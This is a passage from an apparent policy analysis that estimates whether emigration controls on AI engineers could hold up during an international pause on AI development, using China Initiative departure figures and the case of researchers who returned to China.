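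A slower reaction could have the same result. Taken at face value, the China Initiative figures suggest that departures could rise by 75 percent. If they stayed at that higher rate, about an extra 1.6 percent of the workforce would leave each year. These extra departures would add up to 7.5 percent of the workforce in four to five years, well within a pause of ten or twenty. This estimate assumes that the controls failed to stop the one in five who went to non-participating states, and that the whole increase in the China Initiative figures was a reaction to government pressure, which the earlier trend makes doubtful.

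The calculation favors the controls by assuming that all 200 of the original leavers wait until the controls take effect. If 80 of them leave early, the controls keep 90 of the remaining 120, and the gain disappears once 450 additional people, or 4.5 percent of the workforce, have left.

A government may also need to do better than break even. If 50 experienced engineers are enough for a capable team, the 50 who get through in the original example already make one, and one in every five additional leavers would join them. Controls that stopped 90 percent of the original 200 would let only 20 through. But they would still fail to prevent a team of 50 if an additional 150 people, just 1.5 percent of the workforce, left, because 30 of them would go to non-participating states.

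Counting people can also mislead, because the careers of the ten researchers who returned to China suggest that people aren't interchangeable. A control that kept 150 competent engineers at home but led one person like Yang Zhilin to start a lab outside the pause could easily have done more harm than good.
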